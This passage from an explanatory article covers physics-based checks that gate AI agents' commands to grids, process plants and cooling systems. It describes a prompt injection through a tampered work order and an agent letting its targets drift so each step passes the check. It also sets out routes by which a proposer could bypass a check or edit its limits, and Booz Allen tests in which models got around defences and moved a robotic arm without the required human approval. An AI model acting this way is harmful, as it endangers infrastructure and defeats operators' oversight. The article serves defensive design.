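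Taukoor and colleagues also tried two content filters, models that flag harmful text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. Such filters are more useful against requests to bypass a protection, because the wording of those requests is evidence of harm.

### From proposal to release

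After the format test, the check copies the system's current state, applies the command to the copy and calculates the result. If the result is within limits, the check releases the command. Otherwise, it rejects the command and returns the reasons. Either way, it logs the command, the state it used and the decision.

The real system may change between the calculation and the release of the command. An operator could open a valve in those few seconds, so the approval should expire quickly and the check should run again if the state has changed.

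*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes part of this pipeline on a real plant, an air-handling system that dries air for a test chamber. The agent can change setpoints only through code that checks whether the setpoint is on the permitted list, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently changed something on the plant. The code then limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the cumulative change, and enforces a wait between changes. After writing a value, it reads the value back and records the command. These checks don't predict how the new value will affect the air.

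### TwinGridShield

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, adds the prediction for a power grid. The system accepts four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some demand, or do nothing. It applies each command to a model of the grid and solves the DC power flow, the linear model that ignores voltage and reactive power. The release rule is

*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if *a* has a valid format and *f̂*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*, and 0 otherwise

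where *x* is the estimated state, *a* the command, *f̂* the predicted next state and *S* the set of permitted states. In *S*, the grid is still connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the disconnected demand is within a total budget and a separate one for critical customers. A command goes out only if *G* is 1. A refusal leaves the grid as it was, lists the broken limits and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

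Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside *S*, assuming that every command passes through the check, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. The first two assumptions are matters of access control, but the third is never quite true of a real grid.

The set *S* is also weaker than a safe set in the earlier sense, because it doesn't require the grid to be able to stay within limits afterwards.

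Rafy is concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a tampered work order might include an instruction to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command has a valid format and shows no sign of its origin. The check tests only what the command would do.

The experiment used a standard test grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. Rafy varied the demand at random and ran 1,000 trials, half of them representing attacks. Rafy tested four ways of handling commands on the same proposals.

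| Method | Unsafe commands executed in 500 attack trials | Run time, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 421 | 0.31 ms |
| Test the format only | 421 | 0.48 ms |
| Filter suspicious text | 210 | 0.41 ms |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0.44 ms |

TwinGridShield rejected 461 commands across all 1,000 trials. Of these, 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have cut off part of the grid, and 65 would have disconnected too much demand. It blocked no safe commands, and its median run time was 0.18 milliseconds.

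### What the zero shows

The zero is very weak evidence of safety on a real grid. Rafy used the same DC model, state and limits to label each command as safe or unsafe and to decide whether to release it. A command therefore counted as unsafe exactly when the check was supposed to reject it, so even a check with every line rating wrong would have scored zero. As Rafy acknowledges, the result confirms that the program applies its own rule correctly, which is worth testing because a programming error could have let an unsafe command through.

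A random generator, not a language model, produced the proposals, so the 421 doesn't measure how easily attackers can fool one either. Rafy set the generator to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time in the attack trials and 6% of the time in the others. This made the comparison repeatable. The text filter stopped about half of the unsafe commands, but this result also follows largely from the set-up. The trials carried labels for four styles of attack, and two of those labels contained words that the filter looked for.

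The generator also drew its unsafe commands from the eight most severe violations available in each scenario, which are the easiest to catch. A real agent trying to save money would more often propose a command slightly over a limit, where small errors in the check's model determine whether the command is caught.

In a second, much more informative experiment, Rafy left the check's model unchanged but judged the results using different demand or lower line ratings. The figures are the shares of truly unsafe commands that the check released.

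| Size of the error | Demand wrong by up to this much at each bus | Real line ratings this much below the model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand partly cancel, because some buses draw more than the demand figures used in the check and others draw less. But if the line ratings are all too high, every error biases the check toward releasing commands that overload lines. If the records give an 80 MW line a rating of 100 MW, the check will release a command that loads it to 95 MW.

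If the check had used only 80% of each recorded rating, it would have caught all the overloads in the last row of the ratings column, but it would also have made a fifth of the capacity unusable wherever the records were right. Rafy observed no false rejections at any error level, so the check as tested had no safety margin.

All these results come from single commands on a small grid with invented line ratings. They also leave out voltage, and the earlier example of the two-line town showed that a DC check can approve a command that causes voltage collapse. An AC check, which includes voltage, would probably be fast enough, since AC solvers now take only milliseconds on much larger grids.

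### How other grid agents check their work

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) counted five agent systems built specifically for grids as of June 2026. None of the studies of these systems supplied source data for the test cases, so it is hard to tell whether the test grids were ever close to their limits. The paper also points out that a description of a large grid may not fit into a language model's input, and that sometimes the parts that need attention are left out while healthy parts are kept. A physical check avoids this problem if it reads the whole network from the control system instead of relying on the agent's summary.

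*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes the system most similar to TwinGridShield. One language-model component plans a list of commands to repair a grid with overloaded lines or bad voltages. Another component applies the commands to a copy of the network using a power flow solver, and a validator then checks for remaining or new violations. If the plan has not improved the grid's condition, the system restores the copy and plans again. Four of the six language models tested solved every scenario, and the two smallest solved 63% and 44%.

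Rafy's comparison lists this arrangement as a "LM sandbox", which understates it, because the solver actually computes power flows. The more important difference is that Grid-Agent's validation is part of the agent's own planning loop. The procedure ends with a repaired copy of the network and an explanation, and includes no separate check between the agent and the real equipment.

The two systems would also work badly together without changes. One of Grid-Agent's scenarios starts with 29 violations, and TwinGridShield would reject any single command that left even one of them in place. As with the overloaded line in the earlier example, a repair should be tested by whether it improves the grid, and Grid-Agent has such a test.

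*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an agent that analyses grids but doesn't control them. The language model chooses the calculation, and a conventional solver supplies the numbers. The system is meant to accept a solution only if the power balances to within 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MW on a 100 MVA base. Yet in one published example on a 118-bus grid, the agent's answer lists 4,242 MW of demand and 3,868 MW of generation next to "Converged: Yes" and rates the convergence as good. The agent pointed out the 374 MW gap and suggested that the two totals might use different definitions. That may be the reason, but a check should withhold a command until someone has established the cause of the gap.

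PowerAgent is an open-source project that lets language models operate established grid simulators. *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie, 2025), presented to a committee of the Texas grid operator, describes it as a co-pilot that works under human guidance. An engineer, rather than an automatic check, decides what to do with the results.

A benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues, from the PowerAgent community, shows why an agent shouldn't choose what the check examines. Agents could test 80 of the 1,035 ways a 39-bus grid can lose two lines or transformers at once, and had to report the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average, while a simple rule that tested the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%. The benchmark recalculates the physics itself and penalises agents for leaving out dangerous cases. When an agent says a command is safe, a check should likewise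 do its own calculations and look for dangerous cases the agent left out.

Repairing a grid in one attempt is also hard. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gave GPT-4o, a much older model, one attempt to fix overloads and voltage problems. The model fully repaired between 0% and 23% of the cases in three sets of tests. A power flow calculation after each attempt at least shows which repairs failed.

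Georgia Tech's GridLogic instead uses a neural network trained on simulations to estimate whether a command threatens the grid. It sends suspicious commands to a person or a second automated system. This approach is fast and needs no detailed grid model, but a harmful command that the network misses gets no further check. The developers still plan outside penetration testing and a field demonstration.

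### Digital twins for data centres

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a similar gate for data centres and the optical networks between them. Sensors report the state of the computing, network and energy systems, and AI agents choose actions. A digital twin, a simulation of the particular installation updated with its measurements, validates each action before another system carries it out.

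The proposal is a design, so it includes no error rates. It is useful for checking commands because it shows how closely these systems depend on each other. Suppose an agent moves computing work from one hall to another, and the work produces 1 MW of heat. A twin of the computers would show enough free processors, and a twin of the power supply might show enough capacity. But if the second hall's chiller has only 0.6 MW to spare, the water there will get steadily warmer, and only a twin that includes the cooling will show this. Training jobs also change their power demand quickly, so an average load would hide some of the peaks.

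### Commands that pass singly and do harm together

A language-model agent may send several commands at once. Suppose the town with two lines draws 75 MW, and an agent proposes to open line 1 and charge a battery at 35 MW. Opening line 1 would put 75 MW on line 2, within its 80 MW rating. Charging the battery with both lines in service would load them to 73 and 37 MW, also within limits. If the check tests each command separately against the same copy of the grid, it releases both, and line 2 carries 110 MW.

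The remedy is to test commands one at a time and apply each released command to the copy before testing the next. Waiting for new meter readings may not be enough, because a state estimator that runs every five minutes could still show line 1 in service when the second command arrives.

The order of commands matters too. If the town draws 110 MW and a local generator can supply 40 MW, the agent can start the generator and then open line 1, which leaves 70 MW on line 2. The reverse order ends in the same state but overloads line 2 until the generator starts. A check that tests only the final state would accept both orders. A sound check has to test the state after every step, and each of those states has to be tolerable for a while, because the next command might fail.

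Slow drift is harder to stop, because every command can be harmless when the check tests it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found this with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Every five minutes, the model set purity targets for the top and bottom products. The check copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes and tested the result against nine limits.

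In some runs, the agent stopped aiming for the specification after the feed rose by 20%. It took whatever purity the column had drifted to as its new target, then did the same five minutes later. Each target was close to the column's current state, so the simulation was stable and the check accepted the target. The bottom product was supposed to contain 1% of the lighter component, and no more than 3%. In one run without the check, the level was rising toward 69%.

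The check stepped in near the limit, which cut the worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. But it replaced each rejected target with the last one it had accepted, which had already drifted. When the agent tried to return to the specification, the check rejected that too, because such a sudden change would have required a negative flow. Adding a line to the agent's instructions worked better, reducing drifting runs from six in ten to none.

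A longer simulation would not have solved this, since it could not include targets the agent had yet to choose. Limits on cumulative change, like those in *Narrow and Deep*, can help if they measure change from the specification instead of the last accepted value. A rule that kept the bottom target within half a percentage point of the specification would have stopped the drift at 1.5%. It would also block an operator's legitimate change to a different product, so somebody has to be able to move the reference point.

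Most of the check's rejections had a simpler cause. The top product's specified purity and its upper limit were both 99%, so tiny overshoots counted as violations. These overshoots accounted for 534 of the 590 rejections in the larger set of runs. In 318 of the 590 cases, the check replaced a worse target with the specification, but in 221 it rejected the specification and replaced it with itself. The other 51 rejections ended the run because the check had no earlier target to fall back on. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended this way at the first command. Rosenthal also reports that the check caught 100% of the unsafe proposals, and explains that this is true by construction, as in Rafy's first experiment.

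### Goals the physics can't judge

A check can establish that disconnecting 10 MW of demand will leave the grid stable, but not whether anybody should lose power. An attacker who controls what the agent reads can try to steer it towards any command within the limits, such as running an expensive generator all night or disconnecting the same district every evening. Rafy states that a check on consequences doesn't determine whether the operator's objective is legitimate.

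A message's text is weak evidence that a command is legitimate. A program can detect that a message claims the shift supervisor's approval, but as Taukoor and colleagues point out, that doesn't show the claim is true. The approval has to come from a source the agent can't write to, such as the supervisor's own login. A utility could require that approval every time the agent tries to disconnect customers, but let it adjust a pump within a narrow range without approval. TwinGridShield's budgets for disconnected demand similarly limit the damage, though only for one command at a time.

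### Two views of what is missing

*Silent Failures in Physical AI*, by Or, reviews 11 areas of research and concludes that none supplies a complete barrier between an AI model and the machine. It calls for a single decision that also covers whether the state estimate is reliable, whether the action will still be safe later, what to do after a refusal and whether investigators can reconstruct the decision. In one example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin. A stale map shows a clear aisle, but a pallet leaves only 0.8 metres. A text filter and a speed limit both pass the command because its wording is harmless and the speed is permitted.

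Or runs a company, STATE16, and most of the literature in the review concerns robots and vehicles. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, similarly concludes that the individual safety mechanisms exist and that the open problem is to combine them in one design with an end-to-end formal guarantee.

Some AI safety researchers think existing methods already handle the physical side of safety well. Engineers know how to keep a robot arm from hitting people or exceeding a safe force, whichever model controls it. These researchers think the neglected problem is judging whether an action is right in its context. For example, a robot could put a soft toy on a hot stove without exceeding any limit on force or speed.

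The two views conflict less than they seem to, since good components can exist without anybody having assembled them properly. But confidence about robot arms doesn't carry over to a power grid, because an arm has a handful of joints that its maker can measure, while a detailed grid model can have tens of thousands of state variables and depends on records from many owners. In Rafy's test, which didn't include voltage, the check released almost a third of the unsafe commands when real line ratings were 20% below the modelled ones. "Well handled" is a fair description for a single tank with a good level sensor, but the physical side still needs work for a transmission grid.

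## Where the check runs and who can change it

Rafy's proof for TwinGridShield holds only if every command passes through the check and the equipment responds to nothing else. These conditions depend on how engineers connect the network, who holds which passwords and who may edit the check's settings.

Suppose the optimizer for the 500 m³ tank sends its pump rates through a perfect check. The PLC at the pumping station also accepts commands from the operators' screens, an engineer's laptop and the pump manufacturer's remote maintenance service. If the optimizer, or an intruder on its server, can use any of these routes, it can bypass the check and send commands that overflow the tank.

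### Closing the other routes

The usual remedy is to give the optimizer no credentials for the equipment. The optimizer writes its proposals to a queue, the check reads the queue, and the PLC accepts remote setpoints only from the check. Because credentials can leak, the network should also have no path from the optimizer's server to the PLC.

A control loop needs protection beyond its setpoints. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, list three targets: the loop's inputs, the controller's program and the commands the controller sends out. A proposer that may retune a controller or move an alarm threshold could therefore cause an overflow without proposing a bad setpoint. Lampe and Gold advise engineers to review the data points that a controller shares over the network and make read-only any that nobody ever needs to write to. The tank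 level is an obvious candidate, since the check relies on it.

Operators still need a way to bypass the check, because it may break down or wrongly reject a command in an emergency. Lampe and Gold recommend a manual mode at the equipment and regular practice in using it. A hand switch on the pump's panel lets the operator but not the proposer bypass the check, as long as no software can operate the switch.

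The proposer must also be unable to change the limits or the plant model. If the optimizer's database account can edit line ratings, the optimizer could raise a line's rating from 80 MW to 120 MW without sending any command through the check. The people who maintain the optimizer shouldn't have this permission either, because they could misuse it even with good intentions. A team judged on energy savings will see each rejection as a lost saving and may believe that the 80 MW rating is too cautious.

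### Four places to put the check

A check can run in four places, and the response times below are only rough.

| Placement | Data available | Response time | What could disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own software | Everything the AI uses, including its plans | Milliseconds | A crash, a software update or an intruder on the AI's server |
| Separate supervisory server | The whole network, as far as the data links reach | Seconds to minutes | A broken data link or an intruder in the control centre |
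| Local controller | The equipment wired to it | Milliseconds | Anyone who can reprogram the controller |
| Dedicated safety hardware | A few sensors of its own | Milliseconds to seconds | An open maintenance connection or a key in the wrong position |

A check inside the AI's software costs little and gives the AI quick feedback on its proposals, but a single fault can disable both the AI and the check. CISA and its partners warn in joint guidance that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models or deployment software to bypass safety measures. A check inside the software is fine for filtering out obvious mistakes, but one outside it should make the final decision.

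A supervisory server is the natural place to run a power flow calculation, because readings from the whole grid already arrive there. It is also a good place to check commands from language-model agents. According to CISA, operators typically use these models on business networks, so an agent's command has to cross into the OT network, and the server can check it as it enters. But the server holds credentials for all the equipment, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

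The local controller responds much faster. NIST notes that some systems need their computing as close as possible to the sensors and actuators, because sending data elsewhere takes too long. But a PLC has little computing power, and an ordinary engineering change to its program could accidentally remove the check. CISA reports that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state; a check on such a controller shares its hardware with the model.

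Dedicated safety hardware is the hardest to reach. It can compare a pressure with a limit and close a valve, but it has no data about the other end of the network.

### Combining a wide view with a local limit

Suppose the town with two lines draws at most 75 MW and has a battery whose controller has no data on whether line 1 is in service. If line 1 is out of service, line 2 has 5 MW to spare, so 5 MW is the highest charging rate that is safe whether or not line 1 is working. A network-wide check that has confirmed both lines are in service can allow 35 MW. Storing 100 MWh takes 20 hours at the local limit of 5 MW and about three hours at 35 MW.

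But if the battery depends entirely on the network-wide check, a broken data link could leave it charging at 35 MW after line 1 trips. The controller can avoid this by keeping its 5 MW limit and accepting permission to exceed it for two minutes at a time. If no new permission arrives, the battery drops back to 5 MW. Line 2 might carry 110 MW for up to two minutes before that happens. Its conductor can probably tolerate this, but the relays would have to be set to allow it.

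An attacker who silences the check can then only make the battery charge slowly. This default works because slow charging is safe. A generator that supports the town's voltage would need a different default, since cutting its output could cause the failure.

A second, identical server protects against a broken disk more than against an intruder, who can probably get into both the same way. NIST also cautions that redundancy in SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

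### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It was designed to take over the control system and destroy equipment while hiding its presence. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, more than the usual breakage would explain, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), wrote in an article reposted on Seenthis that during an attack by one version, the control room looked normal to both the operators and the alarm software.

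A physics-based check running on a supervisory server would probably not have helped. It would have received the same false readings as the operators, and the harmful commands would have bypassed it because they started in the control system below it. At least one important measurement should therefore reach the check by a route that avoids the controllers. The controllers that carry out the check's commands also need protection, because an attacker who can rewrite them can defeat the check without tampering with it.

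The Triton attackers targeted the safety system itself. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes attacks in June and August 2017 on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. The attackers got through the plant's office and OT networks into its safety system and gained complete remote control of it. Bugs in the malware then caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant shut down safely. The investigation of this shutdown uncovered the attack.

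According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, the safety system had a physical key switch to prevent changes to its program, but the key was in the position that allowed them. Dedicated hardware therefore stays hard to reach only if people keep it isolated. The FBI recommends a separate network for the safety system, locked cabinets, regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the programming position. If other systems need the safety system's data, the FBI advises a one-way gateway, which lets data out but nothing in. A physical check could read the safety system's sensors through such a gateway without being able to change the system.

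According to a US government analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, disabling a safety system does no harm by itself, because the safety system doesn't run the process, but it could be very damaging when combined with an attack on the process. The same applies to any check. The loss may also go unnoticed, because a check that an attacker has altered to approve everything gives the same results as a working one as long as every proposal is safe.

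### AI models in industrial test networks

In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported on tests of leading AI models in an isolated lab network built to resemble a manufacturing plant. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives the testers had set. In one run, a model got from the network's outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The rules required human approval before any physical action.

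Firewalls and similar tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. But the models often found ways around these defences. One model found that a single supervisory gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. A physical check that holds credentials for a whole plant would be a similarly valuable target.

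The security company Frenos tested only planning. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to a given objective. Three of the models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others that Frenos also counted among the most advanced succeeded in only 18% to 32%, and the best American model with downloadable weights in 5%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell why some did better than others.

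Both companies sell security services, so they have an interest in alarming results. A laboratory also has no plant staff who might pull a cable. Even so, 16 minutes is little time for a person to notice and respond.

An agent that the utility installed itself may be a greater worry for a physical check than one attacking from outside. The models in Booz Allen's test started outside the network with only a list of its boundaries, while an agent that helps run a plant starts inside, with plant data and approved connections. A designer has to allow for the possibility that such an agent will find a forgotten maintenance account, whether because an attacker has hijacked it or because it goes too far in pursuing its task.

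### Limits that software cannot change

A spring holds a pressure vessel's relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes the spring. A mechanical overspeed trip similarly uses a spring to stop a turbine that turns too fast. Kenexis' *Spring-Based Cybersecurity* describes both devices as inherently safe against cyberattack because neither contains software. A mechanical stop, such as a block that keeps a valve from opening more than halfway, is safe against cyberattack for the same reason.

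An undersized actuator is another such limit. Suppose the town with the 500 m³ tank always draws between 20 and 60 m³/h. A pump that delivers 75 m³/h can meet that demand, so the utility doesn't need the 200 m³/h pump. If the pump sticks on when the tank holds 450 m³ and the draw is at its lowest, the large pump fills the remaining space in 17 minutes and the small one in 55. The small pump can still overflow the tank, but an operator has more than three times as long to stop it. However, the small pump takes five and a half hours to add 300 m³ at night, compared with one hour and 40 minutes for the large one, so the utility can use less of the cheapest electricity. A float valve that closes the inlet at 490 m³ would prevent the overflow.

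Lampe and Gold give an intermediate example. Engineers set up many newer motor drives through a software tool, so an intruder could change a drive's settings through a maintenance contractor's computer. Some drives instead have small physical switches for these settings. The switches are not foolproof, but someone has to stand in front of the drive to change them.

Kenexis, a consultancy, also says that its review process can make any process plant inherently safe against cyberattack, which is an overstatement. A relief valve prevents a burst vessel, but it doesn't stop an attacker from shutting off a town's water. Mechanical safeguards of this kind are also less useful in a power grid, where no spring-loaded device can keep the voltage from sagging.

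Industry has also been moving away from mechanical limits. According to NIST, digital controls have replaced mechanical ones in engines and other rotating machines for cost and performance reasons. Even pressure vessels don't always have a relief valve. Henry's *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design* explains that refineries have long relied in some cases on system design, including instruments, instead of relief devices, and that the American pressure vessel code now permits this. If the instruments are programmable, an intruder might be able to change the last limit on pressure too.

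### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering, developed by the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, starts from the damage a digital failure or attack could do and tries to design the plant so that damage can't happen. *Engineering-In Cybersecurity* (Wright and Sachs, 2023) ranks the remedies in the order safety engineers use for other hazards. The best is eliminating the possibility of damage, followed by substituting something less dangerous, adding an engineered control such as a manual override, writing a procedure and, last, protecting people from the consequences.

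Wright and Sachs add that an engineered control must not itself depend on a digital mechanism. A physics-based check is a computer program, so it fails this test. It would probably qualify under the broader definition in Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a database of such controls, which includes controls at the "algorithmic" level. The stricter rule is the better guide for the worst outcomes because, as Lampe and Gold concede, well-designed control logic can withstand false inputs but not an attack on the logic itself.

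*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) describes the analysis in four steps. The team defines what the system is for, lists its data points and the sequence in which it uses them, asks what would happen if someone manipulated each step, and then looks for remedies. In one example, a battery's management computer compares a module's temperature with a maximum stored in its memory and disconnects the module if it is too hot. If an attacker raised that maximum from 50°C to 500°C, the computer would still make the comparison correctly but would never disconnect the module. A thermal switch that opens the circuit at a fixed temperature would protect the module without relying on the stored number.

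The same exercise helps a utility decide how much a physical check has to do. If a float valve already prevents an overflow, an error in the check means losing some water pressure or money, and the utility can use a simpler check. The approach is easiest to apply to new plants, because replacing a pump or a vessel costs far more than changing a drawing. Plants still need ordinary security, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes the approach as a complement to cybersecurity standards.

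### Changing a limit on purpose

The limits have to stay editable because the equipment changes. When the utility restrings line 2, for example, the line's rating rises from 80 to 350 MW.

A sensible procedure starts with evidence, such as the installer's test report. An engineer who doesn't work on the optimizer then recalculates the limit. Before the new value takes effect, the utility can run the past month's recorded proposals through the check with both the old and new values. At one proposal every five minutes, that is about 8,600 proposals, but an engineer has to read only those where the decision changes. The comparison also catches typing errors. If someone entered 3,500 instead of 350, the check would stop rejecting proposals because of line 2, which the engineer should notice.

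Installing the new value should require two people and, for the most important limits, a physical key at the machine. The FBI's advice on safety controllers also applies here, including the alarm that sounds while the key is in the programming position. The utility should record the old value and the reason for the change, and set an end date for temporary changes.

This is too slow for data that change every hour. Breaker positions have to come from measurements. Some utilities also vary a line's rating with the weather. The engineers can't review each value, so they should review the formula and its highest permitted result.

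Lowering a limit can usually be quicker than raising one. If a survey finds that silt has reduced the tank's capacity to 470 m³, the operator should be able to enter the lower figure the same day. The change still needs a review afterwards, since false rejections can also do harm. Nobody can complete a review while a line is overheating, so in an emergency the operator should choose from ratings that engineers approved in advance instead of typing a number.

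The records of these changes also need protection. After the August 2017 attack, the Triton attackers broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded. Someone who has the full list of limits can plan commands that stay just inside them. Keeping the limits secret conflicts a little with the earlier advice to tell a proposer which limit it broke. A reasonable compromise is to reveal only the limit that the rejected command broke, and to raise an alarm if the proposer seems to be testing the limits one by one.

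## What has been deployed and measured

Companies have let AI systems run cooling plants, a distillation column and gas turbines for several years. They usually publish the energy savings but disclose much less about what checked the AI's commands and how often a check intervened.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google used AI to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and operators carried out the recommendations by hand. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past readings of thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently the building would use energy. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to screen out recommendations that would break operating limits. In a test on a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by 40%.

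The screening networks probably learned from much the same records as the networks they checked, so the operators were the more independent check. Evans and Gao show results from a typical day of testing but don't report how many recommendations the screening networks or the operators rejected.

Google's data centre operators found that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort, and in 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Software in the cloud reads the sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and discards low-confidence actions. It tests the best remaining action against limits the operators have defined. The local control system then tests the action against its own limits before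 carrying it out.

The second test adds more protection than the first because it runs on separate equipment and can catch an error in the cloud software or a command that someone altered on the way. But if the same people set both lists of limits, both could contain the same mistake. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rules.

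Gamble and Gao report average savings of about 30% compared with historical performance, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. They deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the possible savings. They do not report how often the local system rejected a command or the AI lost control.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

The most detailed public account, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), covers trials that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind ran with Trane, a supplier of building control systems. They tested an AI controller on the chillers at a university campus and at a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather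 and cooling demand, and found that the AI saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other.

The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on future readings. An action limit applies to a number the AI chooses, such as a chiller's temperature setpoint, which had to be between 40 and 52°F (4.4 and 11.1°C) at one site. A program can check that number before sending the command, so Luo and colleagues could guarantee that no command would break an action limit. The guarantee covers only the command, and the chiller might still fail to reach a permitted setpoint on a hot day.

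A limit on a reading applies to what the plant does afterwards. For example, the supply water might have to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C) for the next 15 minutes. Whether it does depends on the weather and the people in the building as well as on the command, so the controller can only predict it. Ten neural networks each made a prediction, and the controller kept an action only if

*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*

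where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions, *σ* their standard deviation and *u* the limit. If the networks predict 7.0°C on average with a spread of 0.1, the action passes. With a spread of 0.3, it fails.

This margin is thin. Even if the prediction errors were normally distributed around zero with standard deviation *σ*, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. *σ* measures only how much the networks' predictions differ. All ten networks had the same design and training data, so their predictions could be close together and still be wrong.

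Luo and colleagues found a worse problem in early versions of the model, whose predictions often didn't depend on the proposed action. The old controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a network could predict the records well from the plant's state alone. Such a network is useless as a check, because it predicts the same temperature for every command. The usual accuracy score didn't reveal this. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what cooling engineers expected. They then retrained the model only on data from days when the AI had been in control, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

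Hand-written rules, rather than the networks, determined how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The AI kept the readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller. Some violations happened because a limit was too tight for either controller to meet. This is reasonable for a building, where a small violation may mean a warm room, but it would not be acceptable for grid voltage.

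The building's own control system also tested each command and could change it. It took control back if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or produced no command, and Trane then had to switch the AI on again by hand. Luo and colleagues don't say how often this happened, but they report that conflicting limits sometimes left the AI with no permitted action. They also found several times that the old controller had taken actions the limits forbade the AI to take, and they relaxed the limits. These cases are probably the closest thing to published false rejections from a real installation.

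One of the AI's strategies shows how a sensor error can affect both kinds of limit. The sensors in the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The AI learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly its limit of 45°F. A fixed limit of 45°F on the chiller setpoint would have blocked this command, which would have been a false rejection if the main sensor was right. But if the main sensor read 2°F too low, the water was too warm and the prediction would not have shown it.

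None of the AI's own limits came from a physical model of the plant. Luo and colleagues chose a learning system partly to avoid having to build, validate and maintain a detailed physical model of every building. They mention constraints from first-principles physics only as future work.

### Cooling results since then

Google appears to have published little about its data-centre cooling system since then. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that reported savings are not always comparable. The Trane trials took place in other buildings, and Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The lower savings in those trials, 9% and 13% compared with 40% in 2016, therefore don't show that the technology got worse.

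The recent design closest to a physical check is described in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba. It tests AI controllers on a digital twin of the plant and adds expert review. On a real data-centre cooling system, it used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control and stayed within all service limits.

The twin combines physics with machine learning. The typical training method that Zhang and colleagues describe is also used to train the physics-informed networks for power grids, so it doesn't rule out violations of physical laws.

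Su and colleagues list other cooling projects. Pilots at small data centres of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS cut annual electricity use by nearly 12%. At a commercial building in northern Europe, spending on heating, ventilation and cooling reportedly fell by 54% after the building's AI had trained on a digital twin. The twin was used to train the AI safely rather than to test each command during operation.

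### A distillation column in Japan

At ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, an AI controller from the automation company Yokogawa runs a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The AI now sets the valves without a local controller in between.

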